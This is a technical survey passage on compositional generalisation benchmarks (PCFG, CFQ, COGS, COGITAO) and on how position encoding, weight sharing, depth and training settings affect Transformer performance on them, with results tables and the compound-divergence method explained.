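Three benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, PCFG, CFQ and COGS, use SCAN's sequence-to-sequence format instead of questions about pictures. Their inputs are richer than SCAN's commands: PCFG uses nested operations, CFQ uses database questions, and COGS uses ordinary English sentences. Each benchmark has its own method for choosing what to leave out of training. Their original scores are out of date, since Transformers with other position encodings and training settings later did much better.

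### PCFG: nested operations on strings

Hupkes and colleagues built PCFG, whose name stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, the kind of rule system that generates its inputs. Each input applies functions to strings of symbols. Six functions take one string: "copy", "reverse", "repeat" (write it twice), "echo" (write the last symbol again), "swap" (exchange the first and last symbols) and "shift" (move the first symbol to the end). Four take two strings, separated by a comma: "append" joins them in order, "prepend" joins them in the opposite order, and "remove_first" and "remove_second" drop one of them. For the input "append swap F G H , repeat I J", the steps are:

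1. "Swap F G H" gives H G F.
2. "Repeat I J" gives I J I J.
3. "Append" joins the two results into H G F I J I J, which is the correct output.

In PCFG, functions can apply to the results of other functions to any depth, which SCAN does not allow. The dataset has about 100,000 inputs, with lengths and depths matched to those of English sentences. To discourage memorisation, it uses 520 different symbols and never gives the functions the same string twice.

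They then designed five tests, because they thought that a single score could not cover everything people mean by compositionality:

- For systematicity, they left four pairs of functions out of training, such as "swap" directly followed by "repeat".
- For productivity, they trained on inputs with up to eight functions and tested on inputs with nine or more.
- For substitutivity, they gave four functions a synonym and checked whether the network's output stayed the same when they exchanged the two words.
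- For localism, they made the network compute the innermost part of an input first, put its answer back into the input, and continued outwards. They then compared the result with its answer to the whole input.
- For overgeneralisation, they gave a few training inputs outputs that broke the rules, and measured how often the network followed the rules anyway at the point in training where it did so most.

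The table shows the results in per cent for three networks, averaged over three runs. The substitutivity and localism figures give the percentage of outputs that stayed the same, whether or not they were correct.

| Test | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, both words equally common | 80 | 95 | 98 |
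| Substitutivity, synonym only in one-function inputs | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 68 | 79 | 88 |

Every network did much worse on the four new pairs than on the ordinary test set, even though the ordinary set also requires recombining functions and strings. One explanation, which the localism test supports, is that the networks learned common pairs of functions as single units. Most of the errors the researchers examined in that test occurred when a function had to work on more than five symbols, the length of the longest string in the training inputs. For example, a network might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer. When the researchers tried single functions on longer strings, the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols, while the Transformer still solved some strings of up to nine symbols.

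The productivity scores alone can't show that a model fails to extrapolate, because long inputs are harder even when training includes some. Hupkes and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on inputs of the same length with and without long examples in training, and it was generally lower without them. Stopping too early explained at most 22 per cent of the wrong answers. The Transformer's 90 per cent consistency with rare synonyms comes mostly from pairs where it answered both versions correctly. When at least one answer was wrong, the two matched only 34 per cent of the time.

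The researchers did not tune the networks for this task, and they caution against reading the table as a general ranking of architectures. PCFG adds to SCAN by separately scoring abilities that a single accuracy figure would combine. For instance, the convolutional network beat the Transformer only on localism, which fits its use of local operations.

### CFQ: questions into database queries

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a data set closer to a practical task. Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network has to translate each question into a query in SPARQL, a database language, that would find the answer in Freebase, a large public collection of facts. Placeholders such as M0 and M1 replace the names of people and films.

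One question is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" The correct query counts the people *x* who meet five conditions:

- *x* directed M0
- *x* directed M1
- *x* edited M0
- *x* edited M1
- *x* is male

In SPARQL, the fourth condition is `?x0 ns:film.editor.film M1`. All the networks in the study failed on this question in every run, and one typical wrong query left out that condition. The training set had 1,432 questions of the form "Did someone do this and that to something?" and 909 of the form "Did someone do this to one thing and another?" It had none that joined both verbs and objects.

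### Atoms, compounds and divergence

Earlier splits held out examples by one visible property, such as their length or the word "jump". Keysers and colleagues wanted a measure that covered every kind of combination at once, and called their method distribution-based compositionality assessment. Rules generate every example, so the method can use a record of which rules produced it and how they were combined. Atoms are the individual rules, of which CFQ has 443 and SCAN has 38. Compounds are parts of this record in which several rules are combined, such as "who" with "directed".

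A good split, on this view, has nearly the same distribution of atoms in training and testing but very different distributions of compounds. To compare distributions, the researchers used the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the two divergences, where V is the training set, W the test set, and F_A and F_C are the distributions of atoms and compounds:

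- Atom divergence: D_A(V‖W) = 1 − C₀.₅(F_A(V) ‖ F_A(W))
- Compound divergence: D_C(V‖W) = 1 − C₀.₁(F_C(V) ‖ F_C(W))

An α of 0.5 weights the training and test sets equally. Lowering it to 0.1 makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often.

Suppose the training set is "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set is "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each set uses the same seven atoms once: two question forms, two verbs and three names. Each atom's share is therefore 1/7 in both sets, so the coefficient is 7 × (1/7)^0.5 × (1/7)^0.5 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. The table gives compound shares in per cent for this case and two variations, counting only compounds of a question form and a verb, in the order "who directed", "did produce", "who produced",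 "did direct".

| Shares in training | Shares in testing | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 50, 50 | 1.00 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.46 |
| 45, 45, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 45, 45 | 0.15 |

In the second row, only two compounds occur in both sets, so the coefficient is 2 × 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 = 0.54. In the third row, the proportions are almost reversed between training and test, but the divergence is low because every compound appears at least occasionally in training. With α at 0.5, the divergence in that row would be 0.40. Each question form and each verb has a share of one half in all three rows, so the divergence for these atoms is zero.

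Real compounds overlap, since small ones sit inside larger ones, and counting them all equally would count the same thing many times. Keysers and colleagues therefore gave each compound G a weight in each example:

w(G) = max over *g* of [1 − max over G′ of P(G′|G)]

Here *g* is an occurrence of G in the example, G′ is any larger compound that contains that occurrence, and P(G′|G) is the fraction of G's occurrences in the whole data set that fall inside G′. A compound that appears only inside one particular larger compound gets a weight of 0. If the larger compound that most often contains it does so 60 per cent of the time, the weight is 0.4.

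To make a split, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to each in turn. At every step it picks the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example if it gets stuck. The first choice is random, so repeated runs give different splits. For the hardest splits, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, the algorithm kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised compound divergence as high as it could, to about 0.7 on both CFQ and SCAN. Splitting SCAN by output length gives a compound divergence of only 0.44. SCAN's original "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, so it partly tests how a network handles a change in word frequency.

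### Accuracy against compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer, which uses the same parameters in every layer. They chose the training settings on a random split so that the held-out combinations could not influence that choice. Each CFQ training set had about 96,000 questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

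| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

They also made splits with compound divergences between zero and the maximum, in steps of 0.1. On CFQ, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On SCAN, it stayed near 100 per cent up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variance in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained 11 to 22 per cent. *-CFQ* (2020) notes the same negative correlation for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

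On a random split, a tenth of the training questions was enough for over 95 per cent accuracy. On the divergent splits, more data of the same kind helped little beyond about 80,000 questions, when accuracy was still far from high.

The correlation is strong, but compound divergence alone doesn't determine how hard a split is. The three MCD splits of CFQ have almost the same compound divergence, between 0.694 and 0.713, but on one of them the networks scored 29 to 37 per cent, about twice their average over all three. Calculating compound divergence also requires a full record of the rules behind each example, which text written by people doesn't have. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, find that more varied training data improves generalisation in a way that compound divergence does not predict.

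*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) grades splits by two other properties. Composition equivalence means that two different sequences of operations compute the same function, as "repeat copy" and "copy repeat" do in PCFG. Module coverage is how closely the positions and neighbours of each operation in training match those in testing. The study varies both properties in a controlled way. At one extreme of equivalence, no test sequence has an equivalent in training. To reduce coverage, it skews the operations at each position in opposite directions for training and testing.

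### COGS: sentences into logical forms

CFQ contains only questions, and its hardest splits have no simple description. A linguist looking at random samples from the training and test sets could hardly tell them apart. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, took the opposite approach and held out combinations that a linguist can name. The network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output is:

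\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each *x* stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero. The hedgehog is x₁, the eating is x₂ and the cake is x₄. The agent is whoever does the action and the theme is what the action is done to, so the formula describes the hedgehog eating the cake. The asterisk marks "the".

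The COGS grammar generates sentence types that make up 70 to 80 per cent of the English sentences in a study of five text collections. The training set has 24,155 examples. The generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, and a single trained network has to handle all of them. The held-out combinations never occur in training, whereas a CFQ split may leave some of the same compounds in both sets. Where a case depends on a particular word, the training set includes one example of that word.

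### Lexical and structural generalisation

Eighteen of the cases require lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a position where it never occurred in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in testing. Other nouns occur in both positions in training, so only the combination of this noun with the object position is new. On Hadley's scale, this is strong systematicity.

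The other three cases require structural generalisation, which means using a known phrase structure in a new position, whatever words it contains. In one case, prepositional phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but modify subjects in testing, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two cases test productivity, with clauses or prepositional phrases nested at most two levels deep in training and 3 to 12 levels deep in testing.

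Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two LSTMs, one reading the sentence forwards and one reading it in both directions. Each model had about 10 million parameters. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on some of the cases, with Kim and Linzen's examples.

| Training example | Test example | Transformer | LSTM, forwards | LSTM, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31 | 18 | 5 |
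| Henry liked a cockroach | The cockroach ate the bat | 87 | 51 | 28 |
| The creature grew Charlie | Charlie worshipped the cake | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| "Shark", on its own | A shark examined the child | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99 | 48 | 45 |
| The cobra helped a dog | The cobra froze | 69 | 56 | 31 |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
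| Clauses nested up to 2 deep | Clauses nested 3 to 12 deep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 21 cases** | | **35** | **32** | **16** |

The networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences. On the 18 lexical cases, the Transformer averaged 41 per cent and the two LSTMs 37 and 19 per cent. On the three structural cases, every network scored at or near zero.

The lexical scores vary widely. "Shark", which appears in training only as an isolated word, is COGS's counterpart to SCAN's "jump" and is almost as hard. In "the cobra froze", the network has to infer from the verb that the cobra is the theme, although "cobra" was only an agent in training. Names were harder than common nouns in the same situation, as in the cockroach and Charlie examples, and Kim and Linzen had no firm explanation for this. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) treats some of these proper-noun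 cases as a separate, harder group within lexical generalisation.

### Random seeds, model size and extra examples

Kim and Linzen trained each network five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The standard deviation of the overall generalisation score was 6 to 8 points, compared with 1 point or less on ordinary test sentences. Scores on individual cases varied even more. As with MAC on SQOOP, networks that fitted the training data equally well generalised differently to new combinations.

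Making the Transformer larger did not help. With 45 million parameters it averaged 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points, compared with 35 ± 6 per cent at 9.5 million parameters and 37 ± 14 per cent for an even smaller model. There were too few runs, and the results varied too much between them, to show that the larger size made performance worse.

More examples helped on lexical cases. With 100 training examples instead of one for each word tested in a new context, the overall score rose to 63 per cent for the Transformer, 54 for the unidirectional LSTM and 50 for the bidirectional LSTM. Scores on the structural cases stayed at or near zero, because extra sentences containing those words add no new phrase structures.

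Accuracy counts only exact matches, so it doesn't show that the networks make different kinds of error. Given "A balloon was blessed", an LSTM produced a formula that was correct except for having "inflate" in place of "bless". Over 99 per cent of the LSTMs' errors on such sentences had the right structure. The Transformer made only 49 errors on them in all its runs, but about 80 per cent of those had the wrong structure. In other cases, it often left a bracket unclosed.

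On deeply nested sentences, 90 per cent of the errors came from stopping too early. Only 0.5 per cent of the wrong outputs had the right structure but the wrong numbers on the variables. People can follow three to five levels of such clauses, so at least that part of the test was reasonable, and the networks failed there too. Part of the difficulty is output length, however. Even on ordinary test sentences, when the output was longer than 95 symbols, the Transformer got only 13 per cent right and the LSTMs 68 per cent.

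Kim and Linzen concluded that models would need a stronger bias towards structure than LSTMs and Transformers have to score highly on COGS, and suggested networks that compute along a tree. Others attribute part of the low scores to the benchmark itself. *ReCOGS* (2023) points to incidental details of the logical forms, and Moisio and colleagues point to the small number of phrase structures in the training data.

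## Position, weight sharing and depth in Transformers

Transformers scored low on PCFG, CFQ and COGS partly because of how researchers had configured and trained them, often with settings taken from machine translation. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, changed some of these settings and kept the data the same. Scores rose from 35 to 81 per cent on COGS and from 50 to 85 per cent on PCFG's productivity test. Researchers could not have seen from ordinary test data that such gains were possible, because accuracy there was close to 100 per cent before and after the changes. The gains came partly from changes to the architecture and partly from changes to the training, in proportions that vary a good deal between data sets.

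### Knowing when to stop

In standard training, every output ends with a special end marker. At each step, the decoder produces either another symbol or the marker, which ends the output. Suppose no training output has more than 26 actions. The training data then fit both the rule "stop when the command is complete" and the rule "stop when the command is complete or after 26 actions, whichever comes first". The two rules give different outputs only for commands that require more than 26 actions.

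Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested whether networks handle longer strings better when the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker is left out of training. They trained LSTMs on strings of nested brackets of two types and tested them on strings about ten times longer. Wherever a bracket could close, they checked whether the network strongly preferred the right type. With nesting up to six deep, networks trained with the marker passed this check 68 per cent of the time, and those trained without it 98 per cent. The task doesn't depend on a bracket's position in the string, yet the internal states of the networks trained with the marker were spread out by position. On longer strings these states went beyond the range covered in training, and the predictions got worse.

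Newman and colleagues then tested Transformers on SCAN's length split, where training outputs have at most 22 actions. About 80 per cent of its test commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never occurs in training. To separate the effect of these missing phrases from that of length, they made new splits with higher cutoffs. At a cutoff of 26, a standard Transformer got none of the longer commands right. When they blocked the end marker and cut the output at the correct length, as Lake and Baroni had done with recurrent networks, it got 76 per cent right. A Transformer also trained without the marker got 82 per cent. Most of the standard Transformer's errors therefore came from stopping in the wrong place.

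### Relative position encoding

For Transformers, Csordás and colleagues traced the stopping problem mainly to absolute position encoding, which adds a code for each token's place in the sequence to the token's vector. A decoder that receives its own position at every step can easily learn at which positions outputs end. Relative position encoding supplies only the distance between two tokens. In the version they used, the attention score of token *i* for token *j* is, before scaling:

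*A*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · (*W*ₑ *h*ⱼ) + *q*ᵢ · (*W*ₚ *p*ᵢ₋ⱼ) + *u* · (*W*ₑ *h*ⱼ) + *v* · (*W*ₚ *p*ᵢ₋ⱼ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector of token *j*, *q*ᵢ is a query computed from the vector of token *i*, and *p*ᵢ₋ⱼ is a code for the distance between them. The matrices *W* and the vectors *u* and *v* are learned. The four terms measure how well the query matches the content of token *j*, how well it matches the distance, how much attention token *j* receives regardless of the query, and how much that distance receives regardless of the query. No term contains the position of *i* or *j* alone, so two tokens three places apart interact in the same way wherever they occur.

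The table gives the median accuracy (%) over five runs on SCAN commands longer than the cutoff. "Shared" means that all layers use the same parameters.

| Longest training output | Absolute | Absolute, shared | Relative | Relative, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 24 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 19 | 14 | 31 | 71 |
| 26 | 29 | 21 | 61 | 100 |
| 27 | 30 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
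| 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At a cutoff of 26, relative encoding raised mean accuracy across runs from 30 to 72 per cent (with a standard deviation of 21 points), and adding weight sharing raised it to 100. Weight sharing without relative encoding didn't help. With absolute encoding, the network failed even at a cutoff of 40, where the longest test output has only eight more actions than the longest training output.

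The weak results at low cutoffs have a different cause. At a cutoff of 22, the score of 20 per cent is about the share of test commands without the "around left thrice" pattern, which is missing from training, so the networks may have handled the extra length and failed only on the pattern. At 24, the pattern occurs in training, but only as a complete command, because joining it to anything else would add at least one action and exceed the cutoff. The word "jump" likewise appears only as a complete command in the training data of SCAN's "jump" split. Csordás and colleagues conclude that relative encoding largely solves the stopping problem but not the problem of unseen combinations.

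*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) found that the best form of relative encoding depends on the task. The study trained small Transformers on twelve data sets, six of them simple algorithmic tasks such as addition. With relative encoding within the encoder and within the decoder, accuracy on adding longer numbers was below 1 per cent. When the decoder also received its distance from each input token, accuracy rose to 98 per cent. Every number was padded to the same length, so the digits to be added were always at the same distance from the digit the network was writing. The same change reduced accuracy on writing a sequence twice from about 45 per cent to below 2 per cent, probably because the right distance in that task depends on the length of the sequence.

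Newer work has not settled on one encoding either. Rotary encoding turns each token's query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a network with rotary encoding learned a rule for selecting tokens by position that also worked at new lengths, while one with absolute encoding did not generalise beyond the training range. However, according to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), rotary encoding as usually implemented may impair length generalisation in practice. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, instead draw position values at random from a continuous range during training, so that the values needed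 for longer test inputs are already familiar. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) reports a 2023 finding that decoder-only Transformers did better on tasks such as SCAN with no explicit position encoding.

### Sharing weights across layers

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has its own parameters. Suppose a network has to apply "repeat" and then "swap" to a string, and it learns to repeat in its second layer and swap in its third. If a test input needs "swap" first, the second layer has not learned to swap and cannot use the third layer's parameters. An operation needed at several depths must be learned separately at each one, from only a share of the examples. When all layers share their parameters, an operation learned at one depth is available at every other. However, sharing reduces the model's capacity, because one set of parameters has to perform every operation.

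The Universal Transformer uses the same weights in every layer. Csordás and colleagues tested a simple version, which is otherwise an ordinary Transformer and always runs the same number of steps. On PCFG's systematicity test, it reached 93 per cent accuracy with 7.9 million parameters, while the unshared network reached 87 per cent with 44.7 million. Adding relative positional encoding raised the shared network's accuracy to 96 per cent. Sharing also made training more stable. With relative encoding but no sharing, accuracy on the productivity test sometimes fell to zero partway through training and never recovered.

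Ontañón and colleagues saw the same pattern on PCFG, where weight sharing raised their largest network's scores from 53 to 63 per cent on productivity and from 75 to 83 per cent on systematicity. On COGS, sharing mostly lowered the score, by up to six points. They suggest that weight sharing suits tasks in which the network applies a few basic operations repeatedly. PCFG is such a task, whereas a COGS sentence mixes many kinds of grammatical rule.

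Sharing weights across layers does not guarantee that a Transformer will generalise to deeper nesting than in its training data. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), Transformers with shared weights were trained on arithmetic, Boolean and list expressions nested one or two levels deep. Accuracy on deeper expressions fell towards chance in every run that had fitted the training data, even though the models were given the correct number of steps to run at test time.

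### Recalling two facts in a row

Experiments on recalling facts show more exactly what goes wrong without weight sharing. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them. Their Transformer learned each fact individually and also learned to combine pairs of facts. For example, having learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it had to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the middle step. Five per cent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a combined example.

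The network fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9 per cent of new combinations of the other facts. After roughly fifty times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Such a jump in accuracy long after a network has learned its training data is known as grokking. On combinations of the 5 per cent of facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps, and neither a larger model nor more data with the same proportions changed that.

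To find the reason, Wang and colleagues decoded the network's intermediate vectors and replaced some of them to see which ones affected the answer. The lower layers looked up the first fact and produced "Michelle", and the upper layers then looked up her year of birth. A fact used in both steps therefore had to be stored twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers. Training did not push the network to store a fact in the upper layers unless that fact had been the second step of some training example. For a held-out fact, the network retrieved the right person but not her birth year, because the upper layers had not stored it.

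A second task supports this explanation. To identify the older of two entities, the network looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. On this task it generalised to facts that had never appeared in any comparison. The same architecture was thus systematic when it could look facts up in parallel, but not when it had to look them up in sequence. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers reuse the parameters of the lower four, the network began to answer two-step questions with held-out facts, though it learned these much more slowly than the other combinations.

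Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a fuller test with a four-layer block repeated one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network is an ordinary Transformer, and it failed completely on held-out facts. With two passes it succeeded after about 7,000 epochs (rounds through the training data), and with four passes, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer Transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, could recover the middle entity but never completed the second step. The looped networks could also follow longer chains of facts than those in training when run for more loops at test time, but too many loops made the predictions worse.

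These held-out facts resemble SCAN's "jump", which also appears in training only on its own. Yet weight sharing doesn't solve the "jump" split, where none of Ontañón and colleagues' networks scored more than 2 per cent. This may be because "jump" never occurs next to another word in training, so the network has no evidence about how it behaves there. In contrast, the entities and relations in a held-out fact nearly always occur in other combined examples, because each entity has twenty facts.

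*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a network with shared weights learns early in training how to chain two facts, and that the long training that follows brings rarely used facts into this existing path. When the training data also showed each held-out fact in both the first and second positions of combined questions, the network reached the same solution in 300,000 steps instead of a million.

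They then taught the trained network 2,000 new facts. It could often use a new fact in the first step of a two-step question. When the new fact was needed in the second step, the network usually identified the middle entity correctly but gave the wrong answer. Shared weights make a stored fact available to both steps, but the network also has to learn to retrieve it using the vector it produces in the first step, and this skill carried over poorly to new facts.

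### Embedding scale and early stopping

Some of the largest gains came from how word and position vectors were scaled, rather than from the design of the layers. With absolute encoding, a Transformer adds each word's vector to the vector for its position, so their relative sizes matter. The standard recipe starts with small word vectors and multiplies them by the square root of the number of values in each. Csordás and colleagues compared this with no scaling and with a scheme that shrinks the position vectors. On COGS's generalisation test, the standard recipe scored 78 per cent, no scaling 62 and shrinking the position vectors 80. On PCFG's productivity test, the scores were 47, 63 and 65 in the same order. The standard recipe's PCFG score had a standard deviation of 27 points, so it sometimes worked and sometimes failed badly. All three schemes scored 100 per cent on ordinary COGS data.

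Early stopping lowered accuracy more. Kim and Linzen ended training on COGS once results stopped improving on held-back examples from the same distribution as the training data. A Transformer reaches nearly 100 per cent on such examples early in training, but its accuracy on new combinations keeps rising long afterwards. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, accuracy on the new combinations rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Also changing the embedding scale, keeping the learning rate fixed and removing label smoothing, which trains a network not to be too certain, raised it to 81 per cent.

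The new score was also stable, whereas changing the random seed from 1 to 2 in the original code had reduced accuracy to 2.5 per cent. On SCAN, Bastings and colleagues had improved their results by stopping training when accuracy on held-back data was best, so early stopping isn't always harmful, but it can't be relied on to pick the network that generalises best.

One remedy is to choose the model using a validation set of new combinations, but most of these data sets do not include one. Even with such a set, picking the model with the lowest loss can mean picking one of the less accurate ones. On COGS and one of the hard CFQ splits, the loss on new combinations rose during training while accuracy also rose. The loss fell on examples that the network got right at some point in training, but it rose by more on the others, as the network became more confident in its wrong answers.

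Csordás and colleagues recommend that future data sets include a validation set of new combinations and a harder test set. Without such a validation set, they had to look at test results, and they report the best embedding scale for each data set. Their scores therefore show what these networks can reach and are probably somewhat higher than a researcher would get by choosing the settings without seeing test results.

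### Which change helped where

The table shows their results in per cent, averaged over five runs. The "original" column gives Transformer scores from earlier studies, and the next column gives scores for the same basic design with the new training settings.

| Test | Original | Absolute | Absolute, shared | Relative | Relative, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, outputs over 26 actions | 0 | 30 | 21 | 72 | 100 |
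| PCFG, productivity | 50 | 65 | 78 | unstable | 85 |
| PCFG, systematicity | 72 | 87 | 93 | 89 | 96 |
| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66 | 57 | 77 | 64 | 81 |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| COGS | 35 | 80 | 78 | 81 | 77 |

On COGS, changes to training account for almost all of the gain, and the four designs score within four points of one another. On SCAN, position encoding and weight sharing account for most of the gain. On PCFG, both the training changes and these design choices help. Much of the training gain there came from longer training, with about 237 passes through the data compared with the 25 used by Hupkes and colleagues.

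None of the changes helped on the three splits of CFQ with the highest compound divergence, where accuracy stayed near 40 per cent on one split and near 10 per cent on the other two. Ontañón and colleagues also found that position encoding, model size and weight sharing barely affected accuracy on the easiest split, where their networks scored about 30 per cent.

Changing the output did help. A CFQ query needs a separate condition for each pairing of verb and film. When Ontañón and colleagues had the network write the verbs and films as two lists, and a fixed program pair them, accuracy rose to as much as 55 per cent. Part of the difficulty of CFQ is therefore in writing out every pairing rather than in understanding a new question.

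Eighteen of the 21 cases in COGS are lexical, so a network that solved all of these and failed every structural case would score 86 per cent. A score of 81 per cent therefore doesn't show any progress on new phrase structures. Ontañón and colleagues, who broke their results down by case, added a copy decoder, which lets the network copy input symbols straight into the output. One of their networks with this decoder, which had six layers that share their weights, scored 47.5 per cent overall, up from 27.8 for a basic Transformer.

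But it got zero on all three structural cases. It also lost some abilities that the basic network had. For example, accuracy on the passive of verbs known only in the active fell from 60 per cent to zero, though accuracy on sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog" rose from 31 to 90 per cent. The networks did better on the structural cases when they only had to label each input word with its role and its parent in the sentence, and a program assembled the formula from the labels. The best of these scored 78 per cent overall and between 23 and 68 per cent on the structural cases. Ontañón and colleagues infer that the encoder may be able to analyse such sentences and that the decoder fails to write out the result.

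### Depth

Deeper Transformers have more steps in which to combine parts, but adding layers normally also adds parameters. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of depth and parameter count. They built language models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters and, at each size, made the layers narrower as they added more. They pretrained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on COGS and three other tasks.

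Deeper models generalised better, but the benefit levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on two of the other tasks. Deeper models also predict text better in general, which could have explained the result. To rule that out, Petty and colleagues took deeper models from earlier in pretraining, when they predicted text only as well as a fully pretrained shallow model, and the deeper models still generalised better. On COGS, only the lexical cases improved. Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed the structural cases, so neither extra layers nor pretraining on ordinary text enabled these models to use a known phrase structure in a new place.

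### COGITAO: new combinations of picture operations

A more recent benchmark combines several of these design changes and still finds almost no systematic generalisation. Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025), in *COGITAO*, built tasks in which a network receives a small grid with coloured shapes and a list of operations, such as "move up" and "rotate", and has to draw the resulting grid. There are 28 operations, and any of them can follow any other. The researchers tested four networks with about a million parameters each:

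- a standard Transformer with learned absolute positions;
- a Transformer adapted to grids, with other position encodings and information about which cells belong to the same object;
- a looped Transformer, which shares weights across steps and can decide how many steps to take;
- a diffusion Transformer, which fills in a masked output over several rounds.

The table gives the percentage of grids that were entirely correct, first for combinations from training and then for new ones.

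| Training | Test | Standard | Grid | Looped | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations and some pairs | New pairs | 16.5 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 0.1 | 44.9 / 0.0 |
| Some pairs only | New pairs | 17.8 / 0.0 | 68.5 / 0.0 | 79.0 / 0.1 | 46.2 / 0.0 |
| Single operations and pairs | Sequences of three | 29.4 / 4.0 | 63.3 / 8.3 | 82.0 / 7.2 | 84.1 / 7.8 |

The looped network usually did best on familiar pairs but no better than the others on new ones. One typical error was to apply an operation from training instead of the one specified in the input. Larger models, more training examples and more training steps made no substantial difference. The main runs lasted about 16,000 steps, whereas the looped networks on two-step recall needed up to a million to handle held-out facts, so a very late improvement is hard to rule out. But the recall networks were trained on hundreds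 of thousands of examples of a single kind of composition, while each experiment here mixes operations that change the input image in quite different ways.

Position encoding did seem to matter when the test grids were larger but the operations stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 82 to 2 per cent for the standard Transformer, but only from 98 to 77 per cent for the one adapted to grids. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to position encoding alone.

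### Earlier claims about architecture

These results weaken many of the comparisons between architectures that came with the benchmarks. The three networks that Kim and Linzen compared on COGS were at most 19 points apart, and changes to training alone later raised the Transformer's score by 45 points. Csordás and colleagues didn't retrain the LSTMs, so these studies don't show which architecture would score higher after equally careful training. The same uncertainty applies to the networks that Hupkes and colleagues compared on PCFG.

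The evidence only partly supports Kim and Linzen's broader conclusion that Transformers need a stronger bias towards structure. For most of the lexical cases, a plain Transformer only needed longer and better-tuned training. The conclusion still holds for the structural cases, where no change to the basic design or its depth has helped.

The evidence that architecture affects generalisation is strongest where researchers changed one feature and kept the training the same. Such experiments showed that relative encoding and weight sharing help on SCAN's longer commands. They also showed that Transformers with shared weights can generalise on two-step recall, where ordinary Transformers stayed at zero however long they were trained. But each inductive bias helps only on tasks that suit it, as with the tree and chain layouts on SQOOP. Weight sharing, for example, helps on PCFG but lowers scores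 on COGS by a few points.

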